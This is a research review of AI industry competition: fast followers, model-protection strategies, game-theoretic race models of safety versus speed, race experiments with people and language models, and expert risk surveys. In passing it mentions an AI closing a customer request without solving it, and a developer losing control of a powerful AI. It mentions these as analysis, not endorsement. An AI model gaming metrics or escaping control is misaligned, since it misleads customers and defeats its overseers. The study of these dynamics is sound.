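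Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their spending on compute severalfold each year, even with followers only months behind. This rules out the strongest version of the prediction, that quick copying stops investment by making frontier models unprofitable. Copying may still reduce investment, because developers might have spent even more if nobody could copy them.

Competition can reduce the return on better AI models and still leave it large. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a paper about AI and renewable energy, analyses two developers that choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. The return on further progress falls because the developers split the market and because revenue grows more slowly with capability when both are improving. But if the potential market is large enough, both still push to the frontier.

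Growing demand is the simplest explanation for the rise. If customers of the $3 billion model in the example paid twice as much both during and after the lead, the company would need a lead of nine days instead of 55 to break even. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since 2023, and he put growth in compute at threefold. Demand fits the recent figures best, but it doesn't fully explain the early spending, because developers signed large contracts before they had the revenue to pay for them.

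Some developers may be investing for the chance of a lasting lead, which they could gain if AI systems come to do most AI research. Even a small chance can change the decision to invest. A 1% chance of a prize worth $30 billion would be worth $0.3 billion, enough to offset the loss from a six-week lead. Narayanan and Kapur consider such a breakaway highly implausible, but companies may still invest for this reason because they act on their own expectations.

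A developer can also profit from a model without releasing it. *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, a blog post by thomaaaskirk, suggests that Anthropic will keep its best model for itself because the model could help build the next one faster. Keeping it private also prevents rivals from training on its answers. If internal use saved $0.5 billion in research costs, the six-week lead would earn $0.2 billion instead of losing money. This explanation is plausible but largely untested, because outsiders can't measure these savings.

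Companies may instead be investing too much. If five developers each believe they have a 40% chance of winning a single lasting lead, their chances add up to 200%, so some of them must be too optimistic. Even companies that make no mistake can invest more than is best for society, because part of what a new model earns comes from customers it takes from a rival, and the developer ignores the rival's loss. Griffith and Van Reenen note that most studies of other industries nevertheless find too little research overall, because its benefits to other companies are larger than these losses. Investors in AI could therefore lose money on research that is good for society.

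Narayanan and Kapur try to show how hard it will be to recover investment in AI infrastructure. They take forecasts of $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment by the early 2030s, and assume that companies must earn it back over five years from a net profit margin of 5%. This would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. The calculation probably overstates the problem, because companies deduct the cost of their data centres as they wear out before calculating net profit. A company with a steady 5% net margin would therefore be recovering its investment and earning a little more.

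Their historical evidence is more persuasive. They looked at six industries that needed expensive infrastructure. In railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines, the companies that built it ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt, and most of the value went to businesses that used it. Only cloud computing and chip manufacturing partly avoided this outcome. Some of the investment in AI may well turn out to be excessive, but investors will know only when they see how demand grows and how long today's chips remain useful.

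### How leaders protect their models

Leaders can try to slow copying, for example by restricting who may use a model. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Restrictions reduce sales, but a longer lead can make up for this. In the earlier example, restrictions that reduce revenue during the lead by a fifth pay for themselves if they extend the lead from six weeks to at least seven and a half. They work less well if followers can open accounts under other names, as American developers' accusations of distillation imply.

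Developers can also hide a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A follower that sees only the answer can't directly train its own model on the steps, but it can have that model try a problem many times and train it on the attempts that reach the same answer. Hiding the steps raises the cost of copying without preventing it, and also makes the model's work harder for honest customers to check.

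Openness can help a developer as well as its rivals. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) modelled a developer that sells a model to an application company, which could later switch to a new competitor. Sharing more information and tools makes the first model easier to adapt, so the application company uses it more and gains experience that is useful only with that model. But some of what the developer shares also makes the competitor's model easier to adapt.

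The developer's best strategy depends on how much that experience matters:

- **When it matters little,** the developer shares everything and charges a high fee, then loses the customer to the newcomer.
- **When it matters more,** the developer keeps the high fee but shares less, to make switching harder.
- **When it matters a great deal,** the developer lowers its fee and shares more again, because a customer with enough experience will stay anyway.

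A law that required full openness could therefore leave society worse off. A developer that would have charged a low fee to keep its customer might instead raise the fee because it expects the customer to leave anyway. The customer would then do less with the AI model, despite having more information about it. The economic model assumes that the quality of the underlying AI is fixed, so it can't show whether openness reduces investment in better AI.

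Moving into applications is the most ambitious defence. A business that uses only a model can often switch by changing a setting, but an application is harder to leave because it stores documents, past conversations, custom instructions and workflows. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to rely on this difficulty, as business software companies have done for decades. Developers also send their own engineers to redesign customers' work around AI. Some users become attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested against its removal.

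These advantages are still weak. OpenAI's store for custom chatbots failed to tie customers to the company, and established software companies such as Salesforce and SAP hold much of the data that would make an AI service hard to replace. Microsoft and Google can also add AI to office software that businesses already buy, which makes it seem free. Some developers would like to charge for results, such as each customer complaint resolved. But a customer could put several complaints into one request, and the AI could close a request without solving the problem.

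If a developer moves successfully into applications, a rival could match its model within months and still be unable to copy what the developer had learned about a particular business. But this protection depends on customers being unable to take that knowledge to a rival. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the first developer finds it harder to keep the customer when the application company can carry its experience over to a new model. Narayanan and Kapur want rules that make such transfers possible before customers become locked in.

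## Mathematical models of racing and safety

Standard theories of innovation are about whether companies invest too little or too much, and they leave out the possibility that the product causes a disaster. Race models include that possibility, and explain how developers can end up taking risks that all of them would prefer to avoid, and when holding back would be in their interest.

### Giving up safety for speed

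Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and each team cares only about its own success. If everyone knows that the best team is at 0.8 and the next at 0.6, the second team can reach a score of 0.6 by giving up all safety. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore lower its safety level to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. The leader's safety level equals the size of its lead, so it halves if the follower halves the gap.

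If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each point of safety that a team gives up adds about one point to its chance of winning. The team's chance of winning safely is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level, and this is highest when the two are equal. With three teams, each has a one-in-three chance of winning and so chooses a safety level of one third.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | Average chance if they know all capabilities |
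|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are, on average, closer in capability. Knowledge of capabilities also makes it more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In this example, all of the increase comes from teams learning their own capability, and the average danger doesn't change if they also learn their rivals'.

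The danger is lower if teams care about each other's success. If each team valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, a team leading by 0.2 could choose a safety level of 0.4. Teams choose their safety level only once in this model, so they can't respond if a rival slows down or speeds up.

### Three developers and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition might speed up development during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three developers divide their compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%, each developer chooses a fixed share for capability research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

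Faster research is dangerous because developers reach each level of capability with less knowledge of how to make it safe. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Going slowly also carries risk, because developers spend longer running models that are already dangerous.

A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the business of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A company that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

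Each developer slows down as long as another month of delay reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls the hurdle. It has up to three parts, measured here in percentage points of hazard per month:

| Part of the hurdle | Common rule for all | Separate decisions, no contest | Racing for the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting longer for the money | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
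| Contest for the prize | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8.3, with rounding |

The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others. Here each developer counts the possible loss of its own business but not the equal losses of the other two, so it needs three times as large a safety benefit to accept a delay as it would if it counted all three. The contest discourages delay much more, because a developer that alone delays by a month is less likely to win. If all three delay together, nobody's chances change.

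The next table shows what developers choose in each case. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a judgement that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
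| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month result depends on the generous assumption that compute doubles every six months no matter how little research developers do, so that it grows almost 3,000-fold over that time. But investors might not pay for so many chips if the models barely improved.

### Restraint by one developer

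One developer can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring.

A rule that covers only safety spending is also less effective than it might seem. If every developer had to put 25% of its compute into safety, racing developers would increase capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the race will not slow under the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

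### What full openness would do

If each developer published every capability finding immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so research would not improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research would also speed up all three equally, so each would weigh the full danger against the full benefit. Rapid copying also slows innovation in the inverted-U model, but here the slower pace protects the companies from a catastrophe.

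Releasing open weights is different because a developer can use a new model privately before publishing it and keep its training methods secret. A release also helps foreign competitors, an effect Gan leaves out.

Partial copying is closer to today's situation. If rivals automatically make up half of any head start, the contest is roughly half as decisive, which lowers research to 8% of compute and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. But if similar products make customers quicker to switch to whoever is first, the contest could become more decisive. Making it twice as decisive raises research to 95% of compute and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. The effect of fast followers therefore depends on whether they make a lead harder to gain or more valuable.

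### Why the model can't show what drives developers

Gan assumes that developers put half their compute into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest for the prize so that they choose to do so, without measuring how strongly real developers compete. Waiting costs and the hazard externality account for 0.75 points of the hurdle. Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 to the contest, whatever the true reason for developers' speed.

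Developers might move quickly simply because they think AI is less dangerous. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, a month's delay would reduce the risk by only 0.63 percentage points. Even without a race, that is less than the reduction needed to justify the delay, so developers would still put more than half their compute into research.

The share of the risk that Gan attributes to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, developers do not choose a 50% share, however strong the contest is.

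These numbers matter much less for the result that one developer's restraint helps less than a common rule. That result would hold whenever rivals don't fully match the restraint and can cause the same catastrophe.

### The number of competitors

In Gan's model with three developers, research takes 50% of compute and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two developers, these figures fall to 11% and 53%. With four, they rise to 95% and 81%. Each extra developer adds another rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the total loss that each developer bears.

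These results assume that a given research share creates the same total danger however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, each may do less research, but total risk still rises with the number of developers in all the cases Gan tested, which ranged from one developer to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a different kind of fragmentation, in which the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more companies. This shifts spending towards speed, according to Gan's account of the paper. Both papers therefore suggest that a market with many developers may be more dangerous, even if it gives customers lower prices. Neither shows that a monopoly would be safe, since a single developer would still ignore harm to people outside the company.

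### Stopping when the rival may not

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin with this exchange and ask what would make such an agreement work.

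In one model, two companies improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. Only further development is dangerous, so a company that stops can safely keep selling what it has already built. A company gains by continuing if the next step raises its profit by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it brings.

A close follower can make the leader continue for longer, because getting ahead is worth more when a rival is close enough to take half the market. In an example based on the paper's illustrative settings, a company whose rival never leaves the starting point stops after 1.9 periods, with a 44% chance of disaster by then. If the rival keeps level, both may continue for up to 3.5 periods, and the chance of disaster rises to 78%.

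The second number is a limit only if each company immediately sees when the other stops. If each company learns this slowly, the first to stop loses ground while the danger continues. Racing until disaster can then be an equilibrium, where neither company gains by changing its behaviour alone. With fast monitoring, both eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first.

Faster monitoring can even make agreement harder when companies don't trust each other. The results below use another of the paper's examples, treating one period as a year and assuming each company thinks there is only about a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is willing to stop at all.

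| Average time to learn that a rival has stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years | They can stop together on an agreed date, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium |
| 1 year | Both race until disaster |
| 6 months | Stopping first is worthwhile |

With a 2.5-year delay, waiting for proof is so dangerous that a company may prefer to stop on the agreed date. A one-year delay makes waiting more attractive but is still too long for stopping first to be worthwhile. Monitoring helps again when a rival would follow quickly enough. These times depend on invented profits and risks, so they are not estimates of how quickly real developers need to detect cheating.

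### Slowing down without stopping

Most proposals for restraint would let development continue at a slower pace. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies' maximum speed. Risk begins only when either company's capabilities exceed the level that safety knowledge can handle.

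The more dangerous the technology, the easier it is for companies to hold back. In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the companies' maximum speed:

- **If racing brings a disaster rate below 0.5 per period,** the companies can't keep to the safe pace, because each gains by racing even if the other slows down.
- **If the rate is between 0.5 and 1,** racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria, and each company prefers to do what the other does.
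- **If the rate is above 1,** constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

A technology that is dangerous to society but poses little risk to the companies is therefore especially hard to control this way.

A follower that catches up does not necessarily cause a race. In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader slows down, lets the follower catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety. The leader slows down because it expects the follower to slow down too. Against a rival that always races, the leader would race as well, because slowing down would earn it about 1.5% less in the paper's example.

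Secret development makes cooperation harder. If a new model stays hidden for six months, and safety advances at half the maximum speed, a company that cheats can gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. Cooperation can survive a longer delay in detection when the danger is greater. With the same example settings but a constant risk above the safe level, companies can tolerate a delay of up to 0.61 periods at a disaster rate of 0.9, but only 0.09 periods at a rate of 0.6.

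Such hidden periods already exist because developers can keep a finished model for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Delaying a release for safety tests can therefore make it harder for competitors to tell whether a developer is keeping to an agreed pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside companies, such as METR, could solve this problem by reporting progress before release.

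### When competition improves safety

Developers also compete for customers, who usually prefer products that don't harm them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of false statements by chatbots, which make businesses reluctant to use AI for important work. A developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so competition should encourage spending on this kind of safety.

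Studies of other products suggest that the effect is strongest when customers can judge safety and switch easily. Companies may then even spend more on safety than is best for society, because doing so can win customers from competitors, as with other research spending. When customers can't tell which product is safer, companies have less reason to spend on safety. Liability can help, because a company that must pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them even if customers can't tell that its product is safer.

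Both incentives are weaker for rare catastrophes. The victims may not be customers, and a developer may go for years without an accident that reveals its product is unsafe. A company also can't pay more in compensation than it owns. If it has $50 billion and causes $500 billion of damage, its owners bear none of the remaining $450 billion.

Competition can also weaken safety by reducing profits. Trout cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted this. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, but the distinction between ordinary and catastrophic accidents doesn't depend on that proposal.

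*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the customers' side in more detail. One developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies running chatbots on it. Both the developer and the businesses can pay for extra safety training. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, so a safer chatbot lowers a business's costs and helps it take sales from its competitors.

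In one example using Tsoy's equations, four businesses sell fairly similar products, and doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents. Each business wants about 41% more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. But each wants about 12% less than it would if there were only two businesses, because competition also reduces sales and profits. More competitors can therefore reduce safety spending per business, even though each is trying to beat the others.

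The developer may spend too little on safety because it can recover in fees only part of the benefit its safety work brings to every business. Tsoy's model includes only one AI developer and excludes catastrophes, so it can't show whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either safer. But it shows why a developer might fix many everyday faults and still take too large a risk of disaster.

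### Whether going fast is in a developer's interest

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that the speed of AI companies doesn't prove that going fast is their best strategy, though people often assume it does. In the paper's analogy, cities might compete to pull the largest wooden horse through their gates because each fears that another will get the treasure first. If the horses are full of enemy soldiers, the city that wins has made the worst mistake.

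The distinction affects whether cooperation is possible. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 points, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, so each can expect 47.5 points on average. If only one rushes, its chance of winning rises to 90%, but a catastrophe becomes more likely. The table compares three levels of danger.

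| Chance of catastrophe if one rushes / both rush | Expected points from rushing alone | Points for the careful rival | Points for each if both rush | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 50% | 63 | 7 | 25 | Always rush |
| 60% / 70% | 36 | 4 | 15 | Do what the rival does |
| 80% / 97% | 18 | 2 | 1.5 | Always be careful |

The first row is the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis described. In the second, each developer would be careful if it trusted the other to be careful too, which is close to what he and Amodei said in January. In the third, developers that judge the danger accurately will be careful without an agreement, but one that wrongly believes it is in the first row will race anyway.

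Grace says it is uncertain which row describes AI, and that until people have established this, they should not use the race as an excuse to impose risks on others or give up on coordination. The objection therefore applies to any model that assumes a developer benefits from winning. For instance, if the first company to build a very powerful AI were the most likely to lose control of it, the prize in Gan's model might be worth little.

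### Copying capabilities and copying safety methods

Quick copying of capabilities reduces a leader's advantage, but the models differ on whether that makes developers more careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, copying leaves the leader less time for safety, and a follower can still win by taking more risk. In Gan's model, complete and immediate copying removes the reason to race because nobody can get ahead.

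Copying safety methods seems more clearly useful, since a better way to test or control a model could make every developer safer. But developers may respond by developing AI faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 63%. Developers then increase capability research, which raises the chance to 66%. With larger improvements, the faster race cancels up to about a third of the gain.

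The response is even stronger in the model where companies eventually stop for good. Halving the danger at every stage of the earlier example extends the limit on development from 3.5 periods to 5.2. If companies continue to the limit, the total chance of disaster rises from 78% to 83%, although disaster comes later. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh find that when companies can adjust their speed, faster safety progress makes cooperation easier, because companies then give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace.

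Arrow's point that free copying discourages invention applies to safety methods too. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and would save each of three companies $6 million in expected losses. Together they would save $18 million, but no company would pay for the method alone. Trout expects this problem to be worst when safety research has large upfront costs. Companies can solve it by sharing the cost, or an outside group can pay. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

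Once a method exists, however, its inventor has a good reason to share it. A catastrophe caused by a rival could destroy the inventor's business too, and sharing a method that prevents it need not help the rival win customers. Sharing a method that makes chatbots more reliable is less attractive, because customers pay for reliability.

The table compares the arguments. Most of the works do not model copying directly, so many entries in the last two columns are inferences from their assumptions.

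| Work | Main assumptions | Main prediction | If capabilities spread quickly | If safety methods spread quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams choose safety once; the fastest wins | More teams and more knowledge increase danger | Smaller leads leave less room for safety | The leader can afford more safety with the same lead |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Companies divide a fixed pool of resources | More companies shift spending towards speed | More speed, if copying lets more companies enter | – |
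| Gan | Three developers share the danger and compete for a prize; contest fitted to an assumed speed | A common rule slows development far more than one developer's restraint | Full, immediate sharing ends the race; partial sharing could weaken or strengthen it | Risk falls, but faster research cancels part of the gain |
| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stopping | Two companies stop once and may not see each other stop | Slow detection can make racing until disaster an equilibrium | A close rival makes the leader continue longer | Companies develop further, and total risk may rise |
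| Fudenberg and Koh, adjustable speed | Two companies can slow down; safety advances steadily | Greater danger and quicker disclosure make restraint easier | Secret leads may be worth less if rivals can soon copy them | Restraint becomes easier |
| Trout | Customers and liability punish some accidents more than others | Competition reduces ordinary accidents more than catastrophes | Similar products increase competition over safety that customers can see | Companies have less reason to pay for new methods |
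| Tsoy | One developer supplies competing businesses; no catastrophes | Businesses spend more on safety than maximises industry profit; the developer may spend too little | – | Businesses spend less themselves, but total safety does not fall |
| Grace | Winning may not benefit the winner | Racing does not prove that speed is the best strategy | Copying a dangerous system may harm the follower too | – |

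## Race experiments and expert surveys

Formal race models assume that developers work out their best move. Experiments can show what people actually do in a race, though only with small stakes and simple rules. In the experiment closest to AI development, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*).

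### The rules of the race

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it was expected to last nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

In every round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

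Choosing Unsafe put only players who won or tied at risk of losing everything they had earned. Their risk was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For example, with a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

The table applies these rules to a nine-round race and shows one player's average earnings in points.

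| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 99 | 7 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once against a careful rival does well at every risk level, because a half-step lead is enough to win. But when the maximum risk is high, both players do badly if they always choose Unsafe.

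### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, publishing them before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, although heavy use of it hurt players much more at 90%.

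Game theory also predicted behaviour poorly here. The researchers' model, with its standard settings, predicts that Unsafe choices fall from 98% to 2% between those two risk levels. It comes close to the data only when they add a lot of random behaviour.

Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People may therefore take more risks when the danger is very low, but the difference was not statistically significant in the regressions. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

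The researchers then searched 2,888 choices by 338 people for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about twice as high if a rival had just chosen it. This effect was smaller in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

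The evidence on falling behind is weaker, and even its direction depends on the regression:

- **In the simplest regression that included race position,** players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the effect was not significant.
- **In a more detailed regression,** players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often after a round in which both had chosen Safe. This was barely significant if the regression included each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant if it didn't (p = 0.113).
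- **After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe,** the detailed regression pointed the other way, with players who were ahead choosing it more.

The paper's title overstates the finding by saying that falling behind "drives" unsafe development. The researchers did not assign players' positions, which depended partly on the players' own earlier choices, and the researchers themselves warn against reading the results as cause and effect. There is also a simpler explanation than fear. Only winners could lose their earnings, so a player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe for the extra points at no risk.

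Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people take more risks than they would alone. Its best-supported finding is that people often respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. This resembles some formal models in which each developer prefers to be careful if the other is.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how seven language models played the same game. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

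| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but its rival's last choice hardly helped to predict its next one. For people, the rival's last choice was the best predictor. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did, but chose Unsafe far less often. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people barely responded to the risk level.

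People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, while three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games.

Instructions that described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the models' share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

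It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected earnings only 17%. The seven models in the table may have understood the game better.

These results describe how particular models respond to particular instructions. They are not evidence about how the people who run Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would behave. A model that often picks a button labelled "Unsafe" in a game also isn't necessarily unsafe to use.

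### Earlier patent races

Economists have long used similar games to study investment in research, usually without any risk of disaster. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 two-player races. In each round, players chose whether to invest nothing, a little or a lot, and the first to collect 16 points of knowledge won a prize.

Players invested most when they were level, averaging about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and about 0.9 for followers. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. In this game, falling behind seems to have discouraged players.

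This fits the escape-competition effect, in which companies that are level have the most to gain from pulling ahead. Kassab and Xie also cite a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition increased investment by level players and reduced it among followers. But in an earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the evidence gave patent-race theory limited support.

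Kassab and Xie's game also included a form of copying. If both players invested in a round, each gained an extra point from the other's work. Players invested more after receiving this spillover bonus, but only those already investing could receive it. The pattern may therefore reflect active players staying active, rather than spillovers encouraging research. All the races allowed spillovers, so the experiment can't show what would happen without them.

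In another experiment they describe, Silipo (2005) let players choose whether to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at first, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. If AI companies behave similarly, an agreement to slow down could be hardest to keep when they believe they are close to a decisive advance.

### What the games leave out

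In the AI race game, an Unsafe choice could wipe out only the player's own earnings, whereas a catastrophe in Gan's model also ruins rivals. The experiment therefore can't show whether people ignore the danger they create for others. Players might be more careful if a stranger could lose money too.

Players in these games also decide alone, whereas at an AI company investors may press for an earlier release and a board or safety team may delay it. The players were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, but a company that releases a harmful model can lose customers and staff, and regulators may fine it or restrict its products. The £2 prize may have been too small to make people think as carefully as an executive would.

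The AI race game's most important omission for judging fast followers is copying, since one player's progress never helps the other. Kassab and Xie's game allows progress to help a rival but has no risk of disaster. A better experiment would include both features and randomly assign which pairs could copy. If players who could be copied took fewer risks, that would support the idea that a lead is less tempting when rivals can quickly match it. Some people would also need to play without a rival, to measure the effect of competition itself.

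### How experts rate the danger of racing

Expert surveys cover some of what the games leave out, because experts can consider real companies and governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey on this subject. It asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

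For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

| Competitive dynamics | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) | 3.49 |
| Average chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) |
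| Average chance of catastrophic harm, with pragmatic efforts | About 7% |

The severity rating tied for the highest of the 24, with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. However, the question defined competitive dynamics as a race "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Experts were therefore judging how bad the consequences of racing would be, not whether racing makes companies less careful, which is much of what is in dispute.

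"Catastrophic" also covered outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion and a global collapse of democracy. The 16.6% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a race will kill a million people. The percentages for different risks can't be added together either, because experts may have counted the same disaster, such as a cyberattack using a model that a company released too early, under several risks.

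The confidence interval shows the uncertainty in the average, not the range of individual opinions. Across the 24 risks, experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. The drop from 16.6% to 7% is also hard to interpret because the survey did not specify the pragmatic efforts. One expert thought companies could fairly easily make the race less intense by forming a joint insurer that set safety standards, but was less sure about competition between countries. Another expected AI companies to release models they knew were likely to cause harm, as car and chemical companies had done with their products.

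### Whose opinions these are

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. When all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The 68 may understand the danger better than the others, or they may have chosen the subject because it already worried them.

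Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company, while 102 worked at universities. Some experts nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

The survey is also not fully independent of the other research on racing. Han, who co-wrote the race experiment, and Trout, who wrote about insuring AI companies, both co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of its co-authors also took part as experts. Agreement among people who have read the same models and one another's comments is weaker evidence than the same number of separate observations. It can show which dangers specialists take seriously and why, but establishing whether a developer cut its testing because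 of a rival requires evidence about that developer's decisions.

Other surveys address racing only indirectly. Trout cites one in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, up from 68% a year earlier. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the share who wanted more priority stayed the same, but fewer people answered "much more". Trout takes the 70% as a sign that the industry spends too little on safety, but the question did not cover whether competition was the cause.

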